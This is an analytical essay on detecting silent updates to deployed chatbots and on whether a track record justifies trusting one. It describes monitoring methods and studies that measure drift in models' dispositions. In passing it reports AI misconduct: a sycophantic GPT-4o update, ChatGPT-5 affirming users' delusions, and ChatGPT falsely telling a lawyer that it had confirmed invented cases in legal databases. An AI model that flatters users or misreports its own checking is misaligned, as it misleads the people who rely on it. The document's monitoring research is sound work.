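### How an unchanged system differs from itself

Anyone comparing results from two dates also has to allow for the differences between two runs of an unchanged system. Most of these differences come from sampling, since the software draws each token at random, and they can be large. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a tester asks all of them on Monday and again on Tuesday. On average, 16 questions will go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The total scores will differ by ten points or more nearly one time in ten.

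Some differences remain even at a temperature of zero, because the other requests in a batch can affect the scores the model computes. Chauvin and colleagues, drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, trace this to the size of the batch, which changes with the load on the server. Batch size matters because of rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits, for example, would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again leave 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Software that groups its sums differently for large and small batches can therefore get slightly different scores from the same prompt. Successive requests may also go to different processors, which round in different ways.

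Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025. The log probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average. Such fluctuations are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. But if a near tie early in a long reply goes to the other token, everything after it may be different.

Anyone who claims that a system has drifted needs to know how much its answers vary when the system hasn't changed. Running the same test twice in quick succession measures this. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did so for one of their tasks, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the March version changed its answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%, so chance could not have produced most of the change between versions.

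Two runs in the same minute may understate the noise if the servers are busier at other hours. A repeated test needs to cover the same times of day as the later comparison.

### Tracking log probabilities

Repeating a whole benchmark every day is expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method, log probability tracking, asks the model for a single token and looks at the probabilities behind it. It works like this:

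1. Send the model a very short prompt, such as "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer these usually return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request several times, and do the same again later, or with another provider.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
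4. Average each token's log probability within each of the two sets of requests.
5. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, if āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i in the two sets and there are n tokens, the result is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Noise almost always keeps S from being exactly zero, so the tester uses a permutation test to check whether S is too large to be noise. The tester mixes all the responses together, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates S again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one. A small p-value is evidence that the responses changed between "before" and "after".

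Suppose there is one token and three requests on each date. The log probabilities are −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 before, and −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7 after, so S is 0.5. There are 20 ways to split the six values into two sets of three, and only the real split and the one with the dates swapped give an S of 0.5. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which isn't very convincing. With ten requests on each date and no overlap between the two sets of values, it would be about 0.00001.

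New weights can change any of a model's answers, so a changed response to "x" can be a sign that its answers on tax law may have changed too. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models and found that the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller adjustments was harder to detect.

### Comparing replies instead

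Most providers don't reveal log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and 164 of them returned log probabilities. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, needs only the text of the replies. Two systems are equal under this test if, for every prompt, they give the same replies with the same probabilities. A tester collects many replies from each system and counts the positions at which pairs of replies differ in characters or tokens. If replies from the same system resemble each other more than they resemble the other system's replies, the two systems probably aren't the same.

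Chauvin and colleagues compared both methods against a plain benchmark of 100 algebra questions. In the table, AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The last column shows how many of a model's weights the researchers had to delete before each method reliably detected the change.

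| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1 in 1,024 or fewer |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1 in 2 |

Log probability tracking clearly costs less, but its advantage in overall AUC over the algebra questions is less certain because the margins of error overlap (0.864 to 0.958 versus 0.802 to 0.944). Model equality testing had only ten replies per prompt and might do better with more. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the set of altered models themselves, so it would help if another team repeated the comparison.

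Only the algebra questions measure accuracy, so they are needed to check whether a model still gets algebra right, however sensitive the other methods are.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Because their method costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and set a demanding threshold to avoid false alarms, flagging a change only if S was at least 1.0 and also 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

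Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but a company that runs it can still change its precision, software or hardware. The figure of 34 is partly a result of which endpoints the researchers monitored, since only 33 of the 189 belonged to OpenAI and xAI. Even so, those 33 had only one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring, while the others had 36 in about 33 years. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

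Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A detected change is not necessarily a change in accuracy, so the 37 suspected changes can't be counted as 37 declines. On one endpoint, the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had changed how the software displays tokens. A move to new processors could also shift the log probabilities without making any answer worse. And a method sensitive enough to detect the loss of one weight in a thousand will pick up many changes that no user would notice. Chauvin and colleagues reasonably argue that companies should still disclose any systematic change, because even a harmless one can make research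 hard to reproduce.

The method can also miss a change that affects accuracy. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning affected only long sessions that users had left idle, so a one-token test through the API would not have detected it. Providers can make the test harder to run. On September 24, 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still allowed one.

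### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

An alias is supposed to move, so it matters how much the answers change when it does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking case from a study of how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 messages. In one message, the user says that the elevators in their building keep stopping on whatever floor the user is thinking of. Graders recorded helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

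In mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour on a benchmark called SpiralBench. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model alias with the same opening messages and found much more helpful behaviour than harmful. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so a new snapshot is the obvious explanation, but the researchers could not confirm it.

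ChatGPT-4o is a useful control because its results were about the same in both months. If the reversal had come from a difference in how the two teams ran or graded the conversations, ChatGPT-4o's results should probably have changed too. The size of the change is less certain than its direction, because the comparison uses 14 conversations from each date and GPT-5 itself graded them. When people graded the October conversations, they found helpful behaviour only about 2.6 times as strong as harmful behaviour.

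One of the two models that Kirgis and colleagues tested hardly changed in two months, so they go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change the next day. They also found that in October, ChatGPT-4o showed much more harmful behaviour through the API than in the ChatGPT app (12.7 against 7.4 on their scale), even though OpenAI provides its API aliases so that people can test what the app does. A change measured through the API may therefore look different in the app.

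### Small shifts in disposition

Tendencies like these are harder to measure than accuracy, because there is no answer key and another model usually does the grading. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that studies often report a change without showing that their test could detect one of that size. Suppose a model gives four harmful answers in 1,000 before an update and nine in 1,000 after it. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

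Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that its operator can shut it down. In the paper, dated October 18, 2026, Kaplan calibrates a test of disposition the way a laboratory calibrates a scale. Kaplan checks that two samples of the same model give a difference of zero, then measures models deliberately altered by known amounts and reports the smallest change the test can reliably detect. When the test finds no change, Kaplan gives an upper limit on the change it could have missed.

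Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. For two of the three dispositions, the test used 30 questions in six wordings each. The calculations treat each question as one piece of evidence, because answers to rewordings of the same question aren't independent. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, which is enough for the changes Kaplan induced but not for a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the model that graded them, so more questions would improve the test more than a better grader would.

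Two of the findings matter for monitoring deployed models. An overall score that averaged several dispositions would have missed the change, because only some of them moved. Qwen, which can reason before it answers, also showed little of the effect while it was reasoning. Even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that its earlier tests had not found.

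Kaplan hasn't yet shown that the instrument works on the updates companies actually make. The two models are small, and training on bad medical advice is a crude change compared with an ordinary update to a commercial system. The measurements also cover how a model behaves and don't show whether its factual answers are correct.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The remaining explanation for complaints is that the users have changed. In July 2023, while people were arguing about GPT-4, the programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more flaws. At the time this was a guess, because the model, the users and their questions can all change at once in ordinary use, and nobody could isolate the effect of any one.

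In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena. (The first author is Zihan Chen, not the Lingjiao Chen who studied GPT-4.) Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. To keep the models constant, the researchers used only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

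For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models held. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't rise or fall. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. If the two answers have quality a and b, and the voter's standard is r, the voter says that both are bad when

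max(a, b) < r

Suppose two models give answers of quality 6 and 4. A voter with a standard of 5 picks the better one. If the standard rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better. A rising standard therefore makes people less satisfied without changing which model they prefer. If one model got worse, it should start to lose more often to the other.

The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so the trend doesn't just reflect new, fussier visitors. (The site identifies voters by network address, which is only a rough guide.) Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher in their first vote, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere. But having just seen a strong model didn't make people harsher in their next vote, so standards seem to rise slowly with experience.

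Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes only went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so people's expectations had risen about as fast as the models improved.

The most serious objection is that people may have asked harder questions over time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts, and the trend barely changed. It was 1.30 points a month even for easy questions in English. However, their data contain only labels for the prompts, not the prompts themselves, so two questions with the same labels could differ a good deal in difficulty. The same trend appeared in 17 of the 18 most-judged models, but that doesn't rule out harder questions, which would have affected all of them. For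 someone with a complaint, the conclusion is much the same whether or not the questions got harder, because people became less satisfied with models that had not changed.

The voters are also unusual, since they chose to visit a website for comparing AI models, and an answer they call bad isn't necessarily incorrect. The study shows that satisfaction can fall while a model stays the same, but not that most complaints arise this way.

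### When the complaints are right

The votes end in August 2024, and several complaints since then have proved well founded. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users objected. Anthropic confirmed faults behind complaints about Claude in 2025, and about Claude Code in a postmortem in April 2026. Rising expectations may have added to the complaints in each case, but they didn't cause the faults.

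How quickly complaints increase gives some indication of their cause. At 1.71 points a month, the share of harsh votes rises by less than half a point in a week, and it rises for every model. Rising standards therefore explain a slow increase in complaints about all chatbots much better than a sudden wave of objections to one product, as happened with GPT-4o. But Claude Code's users complained for more than a month, and not all of them had the same problem, so a real fault can look a lot like gradual disappointment.

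A fixed model can help to separate real changes from rising expectations. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in harsh votes from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from each model's own figures. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A provider could do something similar by keeping an old snapshot and asking people to judge its answers alongside the current system's, without telling them which is which. If both get worse ratings than they did six months ago, the judges or their questions have changed, but if only the current system does, complaints that it has got worse are probably right.

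## Why a good track record does not fix how far to trust a model

When people trust a chatbot's next answer because nearly all the answers they checked over months were right, they rely on assumptions that are often false for language models. Accuracy varies with wording and topic, and companies change their systems. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues from this variation that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability. That seems right, but a user can still make useful estimates.

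### Magnus's argument

Magnus asks whether someone should believe what a chatbot writes without confirming it elsewhere. The chatbot would only have to earn everyday trust. If an online shop lists a product as out of stock, for example, Magnus believes it and acts on it, while accepting that the site is occasionally wrong.

Magnus thinks it makes no sense to give a general truth-ratio for chatbots, meaning the share of their statements that are true. We can't infer Gemini's rate from ChatGPT's. A chatbot's rate can also change between two conversations, because engineers may adjust or retrain it even without a major update. Its accuracy also depends on the topic and on how the user phrases the prompt.

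Public corrections are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Suppose people mock a chatbot for a wrong answer, and a month later it gets that question right. The chatbot may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. Repeating the famous question can't show which happened, so a better test would be to ask similar questions that never became famous.

### Authority, style, plausibility and sampling

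Magnus then goes through five methods that people use to judge claims they find online, and finds that chatbots frustrate them all.

People often trust a source because of its authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any authority, because it has a model of how people write but no separate model of the world. A chatbot trained on talk about chess as well as on games might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, though it had no way to do so.

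Magnus submitted the paper in November 2023, and this part of the argument is now dated because many chatbots can search the web and other document collections. A citation may therefore come from a real record, but the user still has to open the record to be sure.

A person's writing style is usually some evidence of what they know, since people who learn to write like physicists tend to learn some physics too. Language models learn the style from text whether or not they get the physics right, so fluent writing from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

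Checking whether an answer is plausible helps only to reject wrong answers. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and the thesis's name is enough to show that two of the three are wrong. But a plausible answer might still be a guess, and Magnus argues that a chatbot's confident or timid wording doesn't show which answers are guesses. This was truer in 2023 than it is now, because the confidence that models report has since become better calibrated.

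Someone can also look for the same claim in several sources, which Magnus calls sampling. He thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He is right that agreement proves little, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Disagreement is more useful. A user can reword a question and ask it again in under a minute, and if the two answers are incompatible, at least one of them is wrong.

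The remaining method is to test a source on matters one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, although the term here does not refer to a model's stated confidence. In a footnote, he describes the method as an inductive argument from a track record of correct claims to general reliability.

### The inference from a record

Written out for a single question, the argument has three premises:

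1. A share p of the answers that the user has checked was right.
2. The next question resembles the checked ones in wording and topic.
3. The same system will answer it.

The conclusion is that the next answer has about a probability p of being right. If all the premises hold, the reasoning is sound, and the user is like someone drawing from an urn whose contents nobody has changed. With a chatbot, each premise can fail separately.

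### What 300 correct answers establish

Suppose a user has checked 300 answers and found no errors. The model's error rate could still be above zero, because a model that is occasionally wrong can have a long run of correct answers. If its error rate is e, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

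A model with an error rate above 1% would answer 300 questions without a mistake less than one time in twenty. For n correct answers and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so 30 correct answers would only limit it to about 10%.

Someone who asks 20 questions a day and has checked 300 answers without finding an error still can't rule out an error rate of 1%, or one wrong answer every five days. The true rate may be well below that.

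The calculation also counts the 300 answers as separate pieces of evidence. If the user asked 30 questions in ten nearly identical wordings each, and the model gave the same answer to every wording of a question, the record provides little more evidence than 30 answers would.

The user must also have marked the answers correctly. A language model's wrong answers tend to read like its right ones, so a busy reader will miss some. If the user misses half of the errors, a model that gets 180 out of 200 answers right will be recorded as getting 190 right. People also don't choose what to check at random. Someone who looks up only the answers that seem odd will probably find more errors than average, and someone who checks only simple facts will probably find fewer.

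### Questions unlike the ones already checked

Magnus's questions about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name only a handful of papers use, also show how testing a chatbot can mislead. Throughout 2023, if he asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, which was a good answer. If he first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed related subject, and then about its connection to the thesis, ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. Its answer about inductive risk could be pretty good, so a user who knew that subject and tested ChatGPT on it could have gained confidence just before getting a false answer.

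The test question also helped cause the false answer, because a chatbot's prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation. A user can avoid this by testing the chatbot in one conversation and asking the real question in another. Magnus was using GPT-3.5, and a current model might not make the same mistake.

Magnus explains that testing an ordinary source on subjects the user knows works because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the user's did. But a language model's knowledge is quite likely to run out where the user's does, because models are less accurate on obscure subjects and most users can't check answers about those subjects. A typical track record therefore comes mainly from well-documented subjects, while the user most needs help with obscure ones.

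A record can mislead in the same way when it covers two topics unequally. Suppose a user has checked 200 answers and 190 were right, which is 95%. Of these questions, 180 were about history, and the model got 178 right. The other 20 were about tax, and it got 12 right. If the user now asks about the two topics equally often, the expected accuracy is

½ × 178/180 + ½ × 12/20 ≈ 0.79

so the overall record overstates the user's future accuracy by about 16 points, although the model hasn't changed. A user who kept only the total couldn't have worked this out.

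Even 79% is a rough figure, because it relies on only 20 tax questions. With 12 right out of 20, the true accuracy on tax could easily be between 39% and 78%, which would put the combined figure between 69% and 88%.

### The reference class problem

Separating history questions from tax questions improves the estimate, but each question belongs to many groups of past cases. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together. The table below uses invented figures to show the nurse's record for four groups that include this question. The last column is a 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which works fairly well with small samples.

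| Past questions | Checked | Right | Share right | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Medical questions | 80 | 64 | 80% | 70% to 87% |
| Questions about drug interactions | 12 | 8 | 67% | 39% to 86% |
| Drug interactions, typed in a hurry, since the last update | 1 | 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the new question more closely but contains fewer cases, and the smallest has so few that it gives almost no information. The largest group gives a precise figure, but most of its questions are about other things.

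Groups can also overlap without one containing the other. If the chatbot has been right on 95% of the nurse's short questions and 67% of the nurse's questions about drug interactions, neither figure is clearly the right one for a short question about drug interactions.

Statisticians often compromise by pulling the figure for a small group toward the figure for a larger one. If x of the n answers in the small group were right and the larger group's share is b, the estimate is

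(x + m·b) ÷ (n + m)

where m sets how many answers the larger group's figure counts for. With m at 20, the estimate for drug interactions is (8 + 20 × 0.8) ÷ 32, or 75%. With m at 5 it would be 71%, and with m at 100 it would be 79%. The more that accuracy has differed between medical topics in the past, the smaller m should be. The formula makes good use of thin data, but somebody still has to decide which larger group to use.

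Even a poor model can be useful on a well-chosen group of cases. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing. If users learn that it is much more likely to be right on one recognisable kind of case, they can trust it there. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from the ones it gets wrong, and a high overall score doesn't enable users to do that.

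### Whether the same system will answer

Most chatbot users can't tell which version will answer them, so they have to treat the third premise as a matter of probability. Suppose changes that affect a user's questions arrive at random, once a year on average. The chance of no change over t years is e⁻ᵗ, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For six months it is

e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

so there is a 39% chance that at least one change has come between a six-month-old record and the next answer. If changes came four times a year, the chance of none in six months would be only 14%. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, which means nine changes. At that rate, the chance of getting through six months without one is about 6%.

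Under this simple model, a long quiet period is no evidence that the next month will be quiet too. That is a reasonable warning to anyone who relies on an alias, even though real updates don't arrive entirely at random. Companies plan their launches, and a fault may follow soon after one.

Jacovi and colleagues derive very similar conditions from a general theory of trust. They call trust in a model's behaviour extrinsic, as opposed to intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding its reasoning and finding it sensible. A patient can trust a doctor extrinsically because of a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues argue that extrinsic trust in AI is essentially trust in the evaluation method. It assumes that the test data are accurate and represent the cases the user cares about, that those cases don't shift much over time, and that the score measures what the user needs.

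The last of these assumptions is easy to overlook when the track record is informal. A lawyer might find that a chatbot summarises every contract accurately, and then ask it which clauses are missing. Accurate summaries are only weak evidence that it can spot missing clauses.

Jacovi and colleagues also call trust warranted only if it comes from the model's real ability, so that changing the ability could change the trust. After a silent update, someone who has stopped checking answers will trust the new version as much as the old one, whether it is better or worse. That trust may have been warranted at first, but it no longer responds to anything the model does.

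### Hume's problem and the local one

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that past experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof would have to assume that experience is a good guide. His problem applies equally to every prediction, so by itself it gives us no more reason to doubt a chatbot with a good track record than to doubt that bread will still be nourishing tomorrow.

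The problem with trusting chatbots is narrower than Hume's problem of induction, which no amount of record-keeping would solve. Researchers have measured differences in reliability between wordings and topics, and companies have published the dates of many updates. Someone who fully accepts inductive reasoning should use this evidence too, and it suggests that the system will change again. Keeping separate records by topic or using a dated snapshot can help.

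In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) uses the philosopher Eamon Duede's term "brute inductivism" for relying on a track record alone. Rathkopf argues that past success supports a prediction only if there is good reason to think that future conditions will be relevantly similar. Judging this requires knowing which conditions affect performance, and the record alone may not show that. A weather forecaster knows from physics that temperature matters, but a chatbot user has to learn from research or experience that a subject's obscurity matters and that, for example, the app's background colour doesn't.

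### Experts and encyclopedias vary too

People can also sensibly trust sources whose accuracy is uneven, so variation alone does not make a track record worthless. A family doctor may be excellent on infections and much weaker on rare skin diseases, and will do worse at the end of a night shift. Encyclopedias have strong and weak articles.

This objection shows that the reliability of an uneven source can be estimated, but the estimate is still harder to make for a language model than for a doctor or Wikipedia. A doctor's strengths are easier to guess from training and specialty. Doctors also change slowly, and a patient would notice if a different person appeared under the same name. Wikipedia changes more often than any chatbot, but it keeps a public, dated history of every article, so readers can see what has changed.

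Magnus thinks the early worries about Wikipedia were never fully answered and that, to some extent, people stopped worrying. But Wikipedia also changed its policies to make misinformation harder to introduce. Magnus is unclear what similar improvements to chatbots would be. An obvious start would be for developers to publish a dated notice for every update.

Hila (2024) takes a more favourable view in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that language models reliably pass on information that people have already established. A person could then be justified in believing an answer because its source is reliable, even without understanding the reasons behind it. But this argument assumes the reliability that a user is trying to estimate, and a model may be accurate about history but not about tax law. Hila also worries that reliable answers will discourage people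 from understanding a subject for themselves. If that happens, they will be unable to check the model's answers, and so unable to record how often it is right.

### Averages over many wordings

Another reply to Magnus is that testers can still measure a prompt-sensitive model by asking each question in many wordings and averaging the results. These averages are often stable. For example, paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's average by less than 3 points.

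An organisation with a large and steady stream of questions may need to know only the model's average accuracy. A company whose chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month at 90% accuracy can expect about 1,000 errors and hire enough people to deal with them. The average is less useful to a customer who asks one question. If the model always gets that question right, the customer's chance of a correct answer is 100%, but if the answer depends on the wording, the chance may be closer to 50%. The average is still a fair estimate for someone who knows nothing else about the question, but it doesn't make further evidence unnecessary.

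### Reliability as a propensity

Another reply comes from Durán's theory of computational reliabilism, which treats a track record as only one kind of evidence for reliability. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. A program is reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs most of the time. Just as a wine glass has a propensity to break even if nobody has ever dropped it, a new snapshot may have a strong propensity to answer tax questions correctly before anyone has asked it one.

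Evidence for this tendency comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, of three types:

- Technical performance includes error rates, tests on new data and the history of similar methods.
- Scientific practice covers whether the program draws on accepted theories and the knowledge of experts.
- Social assessment includes debate among researchers and attempts to replicate results.

Durán's example of a good score without proper support is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of photos, one from each group, about 95% of the time. (Durán instead treats this figure as the share of photos it classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real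 pattern in the original photos. Durán still argues that its output doesn't justify believing anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection to what researchers know about either.

The theory helps with updates because some indicators still apply after a model is updated, so a user doesn't have to start from nothing. If a company's last five models were all good at tax and the company still tests new ones in the same way, the sixth will probably be good at it too.

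But a propensity doesn't make the premises unnecessary. Durán follows the philosopher William Alston in defining a reliable instrument as one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, so someone still has to choose the range. Replacing the model can also change the propensity. Durán accepts that indicators can lose their force and that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States according to Durán, but only a fraction of its outputs closely matched the judgment of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. (Some of that disagreement may reflect different medical practice instead of errors.)

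Chatbot users also can't see many of the relevant indicators, such as a company's internal tests. Those tests have missed problems before, including when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Durán doesn't explain how to weigh indicators that conflict, so the theory can support a judgment that a model is reliable without giving the user a figure for how far to trust it.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

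The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that we can't judge a system reliable enough for rigorous work without knowing how and why it fails, and that we generally can't know this about deep neural networks. Rathkopf replies that scientists can assess the whole workflow around a model, not just the model. They need to know when errors tend to occur and understand the subject well enough to catch them or limit their effect.

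Rathkopf's examples are scientific systems, not chatbots. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and attaches confidence scores to its predictions. Biologists interpret these scores using what they already know about proteins. SEEDS produces sets of weather forecasts, typically 512 at a time. One physically impossible forecast does little harm to the set if such errors are uncommon and don't all skew it in the same direction.

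A workflow that checks answers can also reduce the effect of an update. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a checking step passes all the right answers and stops nine out of ten wrong ones. The user receives 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 98% are correct. If an update cuts the model's accuracy to 60%, the user receives 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 94% are correct. The model's accuracy falls by 20 points, but the share of correct answers reaching the user falls by only about 4. However, the workflow now rejects 36 answers instead of 18.

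This works well only if the check is good. A programmer can run tests on a model's code, but a person asking about an obscure battle may have no comparable check. An update could also introduce mistakes that the old check doesn't catch. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible to build in a subject where scientists don't yet know enough.

For recommendations, there may be no correct answer to check against. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how widely a single recommendation holds. Suppose a bakery asks a model whether to lease or buy a delivery van. The procedure has four steps:

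1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reorder the options or reword the question without changing the decision.
3. Add reasonable details, such as that the bakery plans to close in two years.
4. Move to a broader or related case, such as other small businesses.

If the model changes its preference in either of the first two steps, the recommendation gets the lowest rating, "no warrant". A change at the third step gives it "conditional warrant", and a change only at the fourth gives it "basic warrant". If the preference doesn't change at any of the four steps, the recommendation has "strong warrant".

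Vardi and Sedoc tested this on 100 choices covering 22 topics. People tended to agree independently on the recommendations with stronger ratings. The link appeared in all seven models and was statistically significant in six. It also held after they allowed for the difficulty of each decision.

The method partly avoids the reference class problem, because it examines the user's own question instead of a group of old ones. But passing every step shows only that the model is consistent. A recommendation based on a widespread misconception could pass them all, and many of the people surveyed might share the misconception. The rating also applies to only one model, so the tests have to be rerun after an update.

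### High success rates and rare disasters

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that even a well-supported reliability figure of 99% is not enough for trust, because a source can be reliable without being safe. An outcome is safe in this sense if it could not easily have failed to occur. In Pritchard's example, nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump.

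The same distinction applies to knowledge. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but Pritchard argues that this person doesn't know it, because a few balls falling differently would have made the ticket a winner. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Pritchard thinks relying on generative AI is more like relying on the odds. It usually gives true answers because it imitates what people who know the subject would write, but it is indifferent to truth and can easily produce a falsehood. So trusting it doesn't give someone knowledge, though using it together with independent evidence can.

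This account fits some answers much better than others. In the paraphrase tests described earlier, GPT-4.1 was right in some wordings and wrong in others on 27% of the questions, so even its correct answers to those questions could easily have been wrong. It was right in every wording on 58.5% of the questions, and those answers look much safer. Staying correct across a few paraphrases doesn't prove that an answer is safe, but it is a reason to doubt that all of a model's answers are equally fragile.

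Success rates also don't measure how bad the errors are. Durán (2025) responds in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that egregious errors affect a program's reliability no matter how rarely they occur. A model that recommends a fatal dose in 0.1% of its answers is correct more often than one that gets a historical date slightly wrong in 5%, but most people would rather rely on the second.

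A user could keep a separate record of serious errors, but rare ones take a long time to rule out. A tester would need about 3,000 answers without a fatal recommendation to show with 95% confidence that such recommendations occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Few individual users will check that many, and an update might arrive before they finish.

### How much an old record is still worth

Magnus's argument could support the strong conclusion that nobody can estimate how likely a chatbot's next answer is to be right, or the weaker one that every estimate applies only to certain wordings, topics and versions, and becomes outdated as the system changes. Magnus avoids claiming that chatbots can never be trustworthy, but sets the statistics aside once it is clear that no single figure covers all conditions. That is premature, because each set of conditions can still have its own figure.

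Even a user who knows nothing about the effect of updates can put limits on the next answer. Let p be the accuracy in the user's record and c the chance that the system hasn't changed. If it has changed, the new accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance of a correct answer must then lie between

c × p and c × p + (1 − c)

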